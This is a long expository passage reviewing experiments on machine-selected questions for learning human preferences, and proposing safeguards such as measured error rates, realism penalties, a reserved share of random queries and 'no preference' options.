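Most people in the studies so far answered questions that researchers had written in advance or drawn at random. In fewer experiments, a learner chose or wrote the questions itself. These experiments are the most direct evidence on machine-selected queries, but most of them measured how well the learner performed afterwards rather than whether the answers were faithful.

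### A blur between a 5 and a 7

One of the earliest attempts failed because of the questions the network asked. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang described a way for a neural network to learn by making up inputs and asking for their labels. The method had a mathematical guarantee for small networks and also learned much more complicated functions in tests. But when they tried it with handwritten digits in 1992, a typical query was something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the attempt failed because people's answers were so inconsistent, and adds that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a category ends. The blur was both ambiguous and unfamiliar, so we can't tell which of the two made the answers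 inconsistent.

Angluin and colleagues responded by letting the person say "I don't know". In one version of their model, the finished program may give any label to the images that received this answer, on the grounds that if a person can't tell what a blur is, the program's answer doesn't matter. That is reasonable for digits, since people rarely write blurs, but less reasonable for moral dilemmas, where a system may have to act on a case the person couldn't decide.

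They also compared missing answers with wrong ones. In their setting, if a program can learn a class of problems efficiently despite some wrong answers, it can also learn that class efficiently despite missing ones. Nobody had proved the reverse, and for at least one class, wrong answers disproportionately increase the number of questions needed. So a learner can need many more questions if people guess when they would rather decline to answer.

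### Declining until a rule comes to mind

People who decline to answer at first may be able to answer later. In a 2014 study, Todd Kulesza and colleagues had people sort documents by topic, for example into travel and everything else. People put off deciding about borderline kinds of document, such as those on rental cars or medical tourism, until they had seen several of a kind, and then suddenly settled on a rule for all of them.

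Huang, Li and colleagues built a mathematical model of this in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016). "Oracle" is the usual term for whoever supplies the labels. The oracle knows how to label some cases but not others, and the unknown cases fall into groups, such as all the pages about rental cars. Each time the learner asks about a new case from an unknown group, she has a probability β of an epiphany, after which she can label everything in that group. Until then, she says "I don't know". With one unknown group and a task in which some rule fits every label, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

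questions needed ≤ M₁ + M₂ + (3/β) ln(4/δ)

M₁ is the usual upper limit on the questions needed when the person can label everything, and M₂ is the limit for learning the part she already knows. The last term accounts for the questions asked before the epiphany. If β is 0.1, she needs to see ten cases from the group on average before it happens, and the term is about 131 questions for a 95% guarantee.

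Huang and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulations, so their results show how fast a program learns, not how people answer. They also assume that there was a right label all along and that the epiphany reveals it, which may not be true of preferences. If the first few rental-car pages are about touring Italy, someone may decide that rental cars count as travel, whereas pages about hiring a van to move house might lead her to decide that they don't. Her later answers would be consistent either way, but the learner's choice of examples would have determined which rule she adopted.

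A learner that asks several similar questions in a row may help people make up their minds, but order effects also tend to be strongest under those conditions.

### Easy questions about robots

Bıyık and colleagues, whose simulations favoured information gain over volume removal, also tested both rules on people in 2019. Fifteen people compared movements in two simulated tasks, one with a car and one with a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 compared movements of a physical robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them.

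People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, as the theory predicts. At the end of each of the two simulated tasks, people watched two movements, one optimised for the preferences learned with each rule, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

That last comparison is a partial test of faithfulness, because it measures what people endorse when they see the result. The ease ratings don't test faithfulness, since the traveller who always picks the cheaper flight to get through the questions would find every one of them easy. Bıyık and colleagues counted wrong answers only for simulated respondents, whose true preferences they knew. They didn't give people any random questions, so the study shows which of two selection rules did better but not whether either is better than random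 selection. They also had people rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so people were probably more consistent than they would otherwise have been.

Since everyone answered both sets of questions, the study can't show whether the questions changed anyone's preferences. If comparing 30 pairs of car movements made someone care more about speed, she would have judged both final movements by her new standard.

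ReQueST, the system that composes hypothetical behaviour for people to judge, was first tested only with simulated users. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried it with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours, which gave the system enough data to generate realistic video of possible events there. One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 randomly generated clips. Judging another 200 clips, which the system had synthesised to have very high or very low predicted reward, took two more hours. The contractor judged each clip by drawing a curve of how well things were going from moment to moment.

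In the arena with the open edge, the trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent by trial and error, and human mistakes during exploration were the main cause of the remaining falls.

These results measure the agent's performance. The contractors had instructions to draw a rising curve as the agent approached an apple and a negative one near danger, so they were reporting distances and hazards rather than their own preferences. Rahtz and colleagues also used only the two selection rules that select extremes, not the one that selects uncertain cases. None of their four comparison agents learned from random clips alone, so we can't tell how much the synthesised clips contributed. The study shows that people can give usable answers about synthesised clips when the clips are realistic and the right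 answer is fairly obvious.

### When the robot explains its question

A robot could also tell people why it is asking a question. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns to carry a cup of coffee, first from demonstrations and then from comparisons between pairs of movements. A person giving demonstrations may concentrate on the laptop and give little attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. The method identifies such neglected features and resets the robot's starting beliefs about them to "unknown", so that selecting by information gain leads to questions about them. It can also introduce these questions by explaining that the robot is uncertain about, say, the distance to the bystander, and asking the person to focus on that.

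Twelve people tried all four combinations of ordinary or reset beliefs, with and without an explanation. In each combination, they answered ten questions about each of two tasks. Resetting beliefs and adding explanations both significantly improved the robot's performance as measured by the true objectives, and each helped more when combined with the other. With explanations, people found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. However, they didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations when they ranked all four.

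Merker and colleagues assigned the participants their "true objectives", telling everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person, and showing them three ideal movements. The study therefore measures how well people communicate a goal they have been given rather than one of their own. An explanation that points to a neglected part of the goal is almost bound to help with that, especially since the explanations in the experiment always named the right feature.

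Asking people to focus on one feature may change what they say about their own preferences. Suppose a traveller would pay $40 more to leave at noon instead of six in the morning. A travel assistant offers her a noon flight that costs $100 more than an otherwise identical early one, and asks her to focus on the departure time. She would choose the early flight if she weighed the price, but may choose the noon flight if she takes the request literally. The assistant's conclusion about her preferences depends on how literally it assumes she took the request.

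| How she treats the price | Chance she picks noon | Inferred value of noon, if the assistant assumes she weighed the price fully | Inferred value of noon, if it assumes she ignored the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it fully | 5% | $40 | −$60 |
| Gives it half its usual weight | 38% | $90 | −$10 |
| Ignores it | 88% | $140 | $40 |

The assistant gets the right answer only when its assumption matches what the traveller did. Merker and colleagues make the assumption in the last column, that after an explanation people consider only the features it names, but some of their participants' comments suggest otherwise. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to use their own balance of the features. If the traveller compromises by giving the price half its usual weight, the assistant will conclude that she slightly dislikes leaving at noon.

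Performance can suffer even when respondents follow instructions perfectly. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, respondents did ignore everything else, and explanations helped at first. But when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers gave a lot of information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others.

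The effect of an explanation probably depends on what it is about. Telling people what a picture shows or what a term means helps them understand the question, which makes them less likely to take its meaning from the questions before it. Telling them what to focus on, as the explanations in this experiment did, affects how they weigh the considerations, which is what the learner is meant to measure. To find out whether such explanations steer people, researchers would have to let participants answer from their own preferences, give explanations to a random half, and then compare the two halves on choices presented without explanations.

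### How questions change what people accept

Chatbots now often ask clarifying questions before they give advice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) tested how this affects people's judgment of the advice. They randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that asked two questions first or to one that asked none. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three firm requirements, and two of the three responses each person received broke one of them. For example, if the lock had to be installed within a week, the assistant might recommend one that the person could install without help, as they wished, but that took two weeks to arrive.

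| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt better understood and more satisfied, though they didn't report more trust in the assistant.

Some of the extra acceptance was probably justified. In the group without questions, the software picked among the possible preferences at random, so its responses suited people less well and gave them more reason to ask for changes. A comparison within the group that answered questions is more worrying. People accepted 60% of the responses when a question had covered the part of the decision with the mistake, compared with 43% when no question had. They also described the mistake correctly less often when a question had covered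 that part, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. A better match with their wishes may explain part of this too, but the responses still contained mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues chose the questions in advance from candidates written by a language model, so the questions weren't adaptive. Everyone with the same scenario and question saw the same two options. But the result bears on the third test of faithfulness, whether people stand by an answer on reflection. A learner might check its conclusions by asking the person whether they are right. Someone who has just answered the learner's questions may look less carefully and approve a conclusion that they would otherwise have corrected.

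Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, looked at preferences that people hadn't formed before they saw the question. Their system generates small apps, such as a meal planner, and marks places where the user might want something different. Some marks ask a question and others offer alternatives, such as a board instead of a list. Twelve people used it for three sessions each and responded to 139 of the 330 marks. In those responses, 79% of their choices were alternatives the system had shown. They also rated the preferences behind the marks, and said 63% had come from seeing the mark rather than being on their minds already.

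This looks like constructed preference, and it suggests that whoever writes the alternatives has a good deal of influence over what people ask for. But picking an alternative takes one click and describing something else takes effort, so people would probably often pick one even if many of them had other ideas. They may also have picked the alternatives because they were good. The study had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues didn't show different people different alternatives for the same app, which would have revealed how far people's choices depended on what they were offered.

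They looked for stable tastes by comparing each person's choices across sessions. They found no sign that people chose the same forms again, but only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare. People were more consistent about how they liked the system to ask, such as whether they wanted prominent or discreet questions.

### Selected questions against random ones

None of these experiments compared people's answers to machine-selected questions with their answers to random ones. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, came closer by giving each of 193 online workers ten questions chosen by the learner and ten random ones. In each question, workers chose between policies for giving scarce hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. Each policy came with 14 estimated outcomes, such as the survival rate in each age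 group. The two sets of questions came in random order, with three unrelated puzzles in between. The learner chose its questions to maximize the worst-case quality of the policy it would finally recommend.

Each set of answers led to a recommended policy, and people then chose between the two. Among the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the selected questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The result didn't differ detectably between people who had answered the selected questions first and those who had answered them second.

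This is evidence that selected questions can lead to recommendations people like better, but it is weaker evidence that their answers were faithful. The final choice was another hypothetical comparison in the same format, and people finished the questionnaire in six and a half minutes on average, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies. If they looked at only one or two of the outcomes, they probably did the same at the end and would have chosen the policy that did best on those outcomes. And because each person had answered both kinds of question by then, the final choice can't show whether either kind had influenced them.

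To detect such an influence, researchers must give different people different kinds of questions and then ask everyone the same new ones. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) did this for online articles. Some participants spent five minutes saying whether they would like to read randomly chosen articles. Others judged articles that an algorithm had picked to cover a wide range of topics, or answered questions that GPT-4 wrote based on their earlier replies. All of them then judged the same set of new articles, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers. Its predictions were significantly better after it had asked its own questions, particularly open-ended ones, than after it had seen judgments of random articles or of the algorithm's selection.

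Besides testing learning speed, Li and colleagues checked whether the questions had changed people's later judgments. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said yes after only writing a short description of their preferences. The test questions covered articles, rules about valid email addresses, and when it is morally acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The shares were similar, and Li and colleagues concluded that the questioning had not changed people's judgments.

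This is only partly reassuring. Each group had 20 to 30 people, so the two shares could easily have differed by 20 percentage points by chance on any single question. Comparing averages also misses changes in opposite directions, which are likely when each person gets different questions. The comparison group had just put their preferences into words, which can change those preferences. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's instructions were to ask questions that were informative but easy to answer, so its questions weren't chosen to be close calls.

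Other studies with random assignment or random questions leave the same gap. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), people were randomly assigned to one of two methods that chose which texts or images they compared, but they were then tested on the options their own method had picked. *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics* reports that adaptive questions gave much more information about car buyers' rules of thumb than random ones did, which again measures learning speed. Johnston and colleagues describe an older trial with laptop bags, probably the one that Hauser and Toubia reanalysed, that did include randomly chosen held-out questions. But it used the answers to check the accuracy of the estimates, and its non-adaptive questions were a fixed set rather than random.

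Some recent tests could not have found an effect on people, because they used data that stays the same whatever the learner asks. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) has a language model judge how well responses match preference profiles known in advance. *VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions by how much they should reveal about a person's answers to other questions, and appears to take the answers from completed surveys.

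No experiment seems to have randomly given people either machine-selected or random queries and then compared the two groups' answers to the same held-out questions. Researchers have compared only how well a learner predicts those answers, which can hide distortion in the answers themselves. Suppose a series of rising prices has pushed the traveller's answers down, as in the earlier example. If the held-out questions follow immediately, the assistant may predict her answers well, but the effect may have worn off by the time she books a month later, and the predictions may no longer fit.

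A comparison group that answered random questions would reveal the shift. In that example, 50% of people would accept the $100 fare without the shift and 38% with it. If each person answered one such question, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly ten times as many as Li and colleagues had. Researchers would also have to repeat the question weeks later, or observe a real booking, to find out whether the shift lasts.

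## Safeguards in choosing the questions

An experiment comparing selected queries with random ones would show how badly selection distorts people's answers. In the meantime, designers can change the selection rule so that it selects fewer questions that people seem to answer unreliably. Researchers have tested parts of some of these changes on people, and others only in simulation. The rest are based on inferences from how people answer surveys and moral dilemmas.

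| Change | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use measured error rates | The rule overvalues queries that people answer inconsistently | People, for answering time; inference, for errors |
| Penalise unrealistic queries | People misread the situation | People, for judging realistic clips; inference, for setting the penalty by comprehension |
| Avoid pairs too alike or too unlike | People guess | Simulation and one person's recorded choices |
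| Weight by the chance of an answer | People skip the question | Simulation |
| Reserve a share for random queries | The questions are unrepresentative or the model is wrong | Inference, with simulations of a related rule |
| Limit jumps and runs | People lose the thread, or earlier questions sway them | People, for robot demonstrations; inference, for preferences |
| Ask about rare cases separately | The other changes hide dangerous situations | Inference |

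### Measured error rates

Information gain subtracts the indecision that the response model predicts for each query. If people are less reliable than predicted on some kind of query, the rule overvalues it. Bıyık and colleagues name learning the response model for each user as future work. A simple start would be to ask some queries twice, with other questions in between and the options in random order, and count how often the answers differ. If a person gives her more frequent answer with probability q, then

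share of repeats that differ = 2q(1 − q)

The learner can solve this for q and use the result in place of the probability it had assumed.

Suppose an hour is worth either $20 or $30 to the traveller, with equal probability. The travel assistant can ask either whether she would pay $100 to save four hours or whether she would pay $300 to save twelve. She should answer yes to either question if an hour is worth $30 to her, and no if it is worth $20. In an imaginary pilot study, people asked the same question twice contradict themselves 39% of the time on the four-hour question and 42% of the time on the twelve-hour one.

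| | Four hours for $100 | Twelve hours for $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer, standard model | 73% | 95% |
| Information gain, standard model | 0.16 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Chance of the right answer, from the repeats | 73% | 70% |
| Information gain, from the repeats | 0.16 bits | 0.12 bits |

The standard rule selects the twelve-hour question, and the rule with measured errors selects the four-hour one. But the error rate invented for this example is high. In the second kidney study, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs at most about 14% of the time. At that rate, the twelve-hour question would still provide 0.42 bits of information and rank first. The ranking changes only if people answer questions about large trade-offs roughly as unreliably as questions about small ones, which could happen if the traveller's value of time varies from day to day.

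Repeating questions detects only random error. If everyone breaks ties the same way, their answers will be consistent, and the low contradiction rate will make a biased question look better. Repeats also use up questions. Estimating a contradiction rate to within about five points takes around 100 repeated queries of each kind, so a designer would have to pool answers from different people.

*Beyond Labels* (2026) selects queries in this way, but it uses measured response times rather than errors. The researchers recorded how long people took to pick one item from a set or to rank the whole set, fitted a model to those times, and chose queries by expected information per unit of time. Time is a rough guide to error at best, since participants in the kidney studies took only a few seconds longer when they departed from their usual answer. The closest support for using errors comes from simulations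 by Sloman and colleagues, in which letting a learner choose its own questions did less harm when the learner's model assumed noisier answers.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each query's information gain, and stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that stopping at that point is optimal, because the penalties for further questions would outweigh the information they could be expected to add. This could spare people the near-ties that come late in the questioning. Once the assistant has narrowed the value of an hour to $24 or $26, asking about four hours for $100 gains only 0.007 bits, so a penalty of 0.01 bits would rule the question out. But an assistant that can invent flights would go on to ask about 60 hours for $1,500, unless the penalty also rises with unfamiliarity. Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated users. The people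 in their study answered a fixed number of questions.

### A realism penalty set by comprehension

Somebody has to choose λ, the strength of ReQueST's penalty for improbable behaviour. Reddy and colleagues tested different values of λ only on simulated users, who understood every query, so the value that worked best in their tests could be too low for people.

A designer could instead generate queries at several values of λ and ask people factual questions about them, such as which way the car is heading or how many people are on each track. These questions have right answers, so the results don't depend on anyone's preferences. The designer would then use the lowest λ at which, say, 95% of the answers are correct. The people tested should not be the ones whose preferences the system will learn, because factual questions draw attention to particular features and could change their later answers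 about preferences.

This use of comprehension tests is an inference. Rahtz and colleagues say people need high-quality clips to give meaningful feedback, and they trained their video model to predict several steps ahead to keep longer clips coherent. Their contractors' answers were usable, but the study doesn't show how much clip quality could drop before the answers got worse.

The penalty also applies to anything rare in the training data, even something as ordinary as a stationary car, and tuning can't fix this. Contradictory profiles hardly affected people's attention in the eye-tracking experiment, so a heavy penalty on odd combinations may discard information for little benefit. A comprehension test doesn't catch every unfamiliar query either, because people can understand an offer of 60 hours for $1,500 without having a settled view of it.

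Another way to keep queries realistic is to compute the best invented pair and then ask about a similar pair of real items. Replacing each invented item with its nearest real neighbour can spoil the comparison, because the replacements may differ from each other in a different way than the invented items did. Nadagouda and colleagues instead look for the real pair that loses the least information. On a synthetic set of 100 items, their method did as well as checking every pair and was faster, while a method based on nearest neighbours stopped improving. Although the items in these queries are real, people may never face a choice between them.

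### Pairs that are too alike or too unlike

Under the standard response model, making both differences between two flights larger makes the choice clearer, however far the learner goes. Info-Synth, the method that Nadagouda and colleagues propose, assumes that this stops being true at some point. It represents each person by an ideal point, the combination of features she would like best, and assumes that she prefers whichever option is nearer to it. The further an option is from her ideal, the less precisely she can judge it. If d_A and d_B are the squared distances of the two options from her ideal, then

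P(choose A) = Φ((d_B − d_A) / (σ√(d_A² + d_B²)))

Φ is the logistic curve and σ sets the amount of noise.

Take departure times. The assistant thinks the traveller's ideal is either 10:00 or 14:00, with equal probability, and σ is 0.5.

| Departure times offered | Chance she picks the one nearer her ideal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 or 12:15 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10:00 or 14:00 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
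| 02:00 or 22:00 | 73% | 0.16 bits |

If the noise were constant, the last pair would be the easiest, because it has the largest difference in squared distance. With Info-Synth's noise, the middle pair is best. Someone who wants to leave at 14:00 dislikes both 02:00 and 22:00, and may not care much which is worse.

Nadagouda and colleagues assert that people judge best when the options are a middle distance apart, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They tested Info-Synth on synthetic data and a simulated robot. They tested a version restricted to real items on one person's recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A designer could check the assumption by asking the same queries more than once at several distances. If it is right, people should contradict themselves less often as the options move apart, then more often as the distance keeps growing.

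Info-Synth doesn't prevent near-ties. It centres each pair on the current estimate of the person's ideal, so as the estimate improves, the two options end up equally far from what she wants, on opposite sides. If her ideal is a noon flight, flights at 10:00 and 14:00 are equally good. She can easily tell them apart, but their order on the screen could still decide her answer.

### The chance of getting an answer

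People skip some questions, and a question that nobody answers teaches the learner nothing. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, therefore choose questions by

effective information gain = estimated chance of an answer × information gain

They consider surveys in which each question lists some of the available products and asks which one people prefer. The learner estimates a separate chance for each length of list:

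(times answered + α) / (times asked + α + β)

α and β represent the learner's starting guess. Suppose both are 1, and people have answered 18 of 20 questions with two options and 10 of 20 with seven. The estimated chances of getting an answer are then 86% and 50%. Multiplying by these chances gives a score of 0.30 for a seven-option question worth 0.6 bits and 0.35 for a two-option question worth 0.4 bits, so the learner asks the two-option question.

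In a simulation with seven products and 100 questions, the final squared error was 0.0152 when the learner maximised ordinary information gain, 0.0130 when it asked random questions and 0.0119 when it maximised effective information gain. Selecting questions without considering the chance of an answer was thus worse than choosing them at random. Maximising effective information gain reduced the error by only about 9% compared with random questions, and the simulated respondents had fixed preferences whenever they answered.

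This version changes nothing for a learner that always offers two options, because every question has the same estimated chance of being answered. The learner would have to estimate how often people answer close or unfamiliar questions, which the simulation didn't test. People would also need an acceptable way to decline. Even then, an answer doesn't prove that someone has an opinion, since the Cincinnati residents took sides on a fictitious law. A learner that favours questions people readily answer could end up choosing ones they answer without thinking. It could also neglect situations where people are undecided but the system will still have to act.

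### A reserved share of random queries

All these rules rely on a model of how people answer, and the model may be wrong. Random queries offer some protection. Before each question, the assistant could ignore its selection rule with a probability of, say, 20%, and draw a choice at random from those that travellers actually face. It would record its prediction of the answer, ask the question, and then learn from the answer as usual. These predictions and answers would form a test set not chosen by the selection rule.

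The random share also limits how unrepresentative the questions can become. If a share r of them comes from the deployment distribution, every situation appears at least r times as often in the questions as it does in deployment, so on average

frequency in deployment / frequency in the questions ≤ 1/r

When the random share r is 20%, the ratio in the error bound that Tang and colleagues proved can't exceed 5, but the ratio has no fixed limit if there is no random share.

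Random queries also interrupt the selected sequence. If the assistant has been raising its prices, a random flight will sometimes follow a more expensive one, which helps the learner separate the traveller's preference from the effect of the previous price. But because the random queries are mixed in with the selected ones, the selected questions still influence the test answers that follow them. Asking a few random queries before any selected ones would give a cleaner comparison.

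If a random query carries a quarter as much information as a selected one, reserving 20% of the questions for random queries means asking about 18% more questions to get the same information, which is a moderate increase. Checking accuracy for one person is harder, because an estimate from ten random answers will typically be off by 13 points if the true accuracy is 80%. Pooling ten answers from each of 200 people reduces that error to about one point, although the average could hide people for whom the learner does badly.

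Reserving a random share is an inference. Tang and colleagues tested a related rule in simulation, which scores each query by

information gain × (1 − λ × D_after / D_before)

D measures how far the questions asked so far depart from the deployment distribution, and it is calculated with and without the new question. With λ at 0.5, a query that reduces D by 10% keeps 55% of its information gain, while a query that increases D by half keeps only 25%. When the learner wrongly fitted a straight line to a curve, this rule led to better predictions than plain information gain or random questions. It also did better than plain information gain at locating the sources of a signal.

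A more elaborate rule, which also favoured questions whose errors were likely to offset the model's own, did best in all three of their experiments. In two of them, its questions were the least representative of any rule's. Representative questions are therefore not always best for training a wrong model, but they remain the natural choice for testing it, which is the stronger reason to reserve a random share.

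### Jumps between topics and runs of similar queries

A learner that scores each query separately may jump between topics or ask ten nearly identical questions in a row. People have to work out the new situation from scratch after each jump, and order effects are likely to be strongest when similar questions follow one another.

The evidence on jumps comes from people teaching robots. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 26 people used a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. One group's starting positions moved gradually away from the goal, while the other group gave demonstrations wherever the learner was uncertain. The first group had a median of 5 failed attempts while completing ten successful demonstrations, compared with 11 for the second, and needed less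 than half the time. Reported workload didn't differ detectably, perhaps because the joystick was awkward for everyone.

This is weaker evidence about jumps than it seems, because the gradual sequence started nearer the goal, where the task was shorter. Demonstrations also test skill, not preference. Afterwards, 54% of the first group said they had changed how they chose starting positions, compared with 38% of the second. Such a change helps when a robot needs better teachers, but it would be a problem when the aim is to measure what people already want, because the questions would have altered those preferences.

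In *EgoAsk* (2026), 18 people taught a household robot about personal objects. They reported needing to reconstruct the context more when the robot saved its questions until after the task than when it used the researchers' own method. That finding comes from a single questionnaire item, and the three items meant to measure the burden agreed poorly with one another.

Runs of questions on one topic are probably the more serious problem for preferences, since scattering the inflation questions in the survey on the Monetary Control Bill removed their effect. A selection rule could allow at most three queries in a row about the same trade-off, then move to a related one and introduce it with a sentence of background. If the queries involve prices, the rule could make each price equally likely to follow a lower or a higher one. Both limits are inferences, and the number three is a guess that a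 designer would have to test.

The cost term in Bıyık and colleagues' rule could enforce such a limit, because they let it depend on how many similar questions the person has already seen. In their simulations, however, the term favoured pairs in which one feature differs much more than all the others, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. Weighting it too heavily would make the questions less informative, since a choice between two flights that differ almost entirely in price reveals little about how the traveller trades money against time.

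### Rare cases with high stakes

The main objection to these safeguards is that they steer the learner towards ordinary situations, although rare ones may matter most. In the car-racing experiment, Reddy and colleagues removed ReQueST's four selection rules one at a time. Performance suffered most without the rule that selected behaviour with low predicted reward, because the ordinary data contained few examples of a car leaving the road.

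A modest realism penalty can exclude such cases entirely. Suppose the learner measures information in bits, uses natural logarithms for the penalty, and sets λ to 0.1. A situation that occurs once in a million trips then scores about 1.15 less than one that occurs once in ten. The answer to a two-option question provides at most 1 bit, so the learner will never choose the rare situation over the common one. Random queries don't solve this. If the assistant draws 2,000 of them across all its users, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 trips has only an 18% chance of appearing.

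Designers could keep the penalty for everyday questions and ask about rare cases separately, choosing those cases by how much harm a mistake could do. They would tell people that the situation is unusual, explain the relevant facts and give them more time. They would also label these answers and store them apart from the others, so that a reaction to an emergency didn't automatically change the system's estimate of everyday preferences. These questions would come in a later session, since judging one striking case can change how people judge the next.

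Many rare cases, such as a car leaving the road, need little of this care, and a system can ask about them as soon as people can see what is happening. The extra context and time are for cases that are both unfamiliar and closely balanced, such as a choice between two groups of pedestrians. In those cases, designers can check people's answers against the everyday model's predictions. If the two differ, either the model has left something out or the answer is unreliable, and the designers should find out which before the system acts on the answer.

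The separate stream is an inference, and parts of it might not work. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, pausing to think about other descriptions of a moral dilemma did not reduce order effects, so extra time alone may not help. Calling a case unusual could also make it feel less real, which might change people's answers. Twice as many students refused to redirect the shock when they only read about the mice. The best evidence for the separate stream comes from Rahtz and colleagues, whose contractors spent about 90 seconds on each clip, although the clips lasted less than a second. But the dangers in those clips were obvious, and the contractors had instructions for scoring them.

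Sometimes the learner may not need to show people a disaster to learn to avoid it. Rahtz and colleagues removed every exploratory run in which a contractor had fallen off the edge, retrained the system and collected new feedback. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe, apparently because the contractors had given negative scores to clips in which the agent merely came close to the edge.

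## Safeguards in asking the questions and checking the answers

Even a well-chosen question can get a distorted answer if the screen always lists the faster flight first, or if the traveller can't say that she has no preference. Designers can prevent some distortions by changing how they present questions. They can detect others only by asking some questions twice or comparing answers from people who saw different versions.

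### Randomising what shouldn't matter

The easiest measure is to randomize which option comes first and the order of the features listed on the screen. Designers can't simply subtract a standard correction, because the direction of the order effect varies. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second of two chatbot replies higher, while Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items shown in quick succession. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time.

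An average of 50% can hide annotators who lean in opposite directions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of comparisons won by option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators.

Randomising the order makes the leans nearly cancel on average, though each answer is still affected. Suppose the traveller prefers the faster flight by one unit of u, so the logistic formula gives it a 73% chance. If she also leans half a unit towards whichever flight comes first, she picks the faster one 82% of the time when it is first and 62% when it is second. The average is 72%, close to the 73% she would give without the lean.

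Starting prices need the same treatment. Hurd and colleagues open their chapter on anchoring with a remark by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: "Collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent." Random starting prices let designers measure the average anchoring effect, but they don't correct the figure for any one traveller, such as the $88 or $112 in the anchoring example. The assistant could run two short searches, one starting low and one starting high, with unrelated questions in between, and treat the gap between the results as a sign of how uncertain it should be. The first search may still influence the second, so this method can help detect anchoring but doesn't remove it.

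### Letting people decline

People decline to answer for different reasons. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists mixed feelings, neutrality, failure to understand the question and a wish to save effort, among others. A single "don't know" button combines them all, so it would be better to offer three:

- "No preference" suggests a near-tie. The learner can count it as half an answer for each option, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) do in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.
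- "Cannot judge" should leave the estimate of her preferences unchanged.
- "Missing information" points to a fault in the question. If many travellers press it and ask when the flights leave, the designers should add departure times.

Survey researchers disagree about whether such options help. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued that they mostly discourage effort. In nine experiments from three household surveys, the options attracted the least educated respondents most. Many survey organisations stopped offering them because they believed the options shrink the sample without improving the answers.

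Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this again online. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight political issues and gave a randomly chosen half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions, but people without the option skipped only 10 of 19,240. People with it declined to answer 15% of the time, and 38.5% of the time on the estate tax. A learner that allows skipping but offers no "don't know" option will therefore collect an answer from nearly everyone, including people who have no opinion.

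The option changed the overall balance of opinion by three percentage points at most, but it mattered more for people who knew little about politics. Without the option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. We would expect this if people without an opinion had been guessing. On three of the eight issues, however, this group's answers didn't shift in the expected direction, perhaps because some people answered from whatever consideration came to mind. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, who study opinions about fictitious topics, likewise distinguish guessing at random from trying to work out what the question probably means. The second is worse for a learner because the guesses can all lean the same way, as with the Monetary Control Bill.

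Opt-outs seem worth offering when a learner asks about unfamiliar situations, since they made the most difference on obscure issues. Some people will still use them to save effort, so the learner could follow "no preference" with "If you had to choose, which would it be?" and store the second answer separately. It shouldn't treat the two answers alike. One of Elkjær and Wlezien's participants, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax, was asked again without that option and complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

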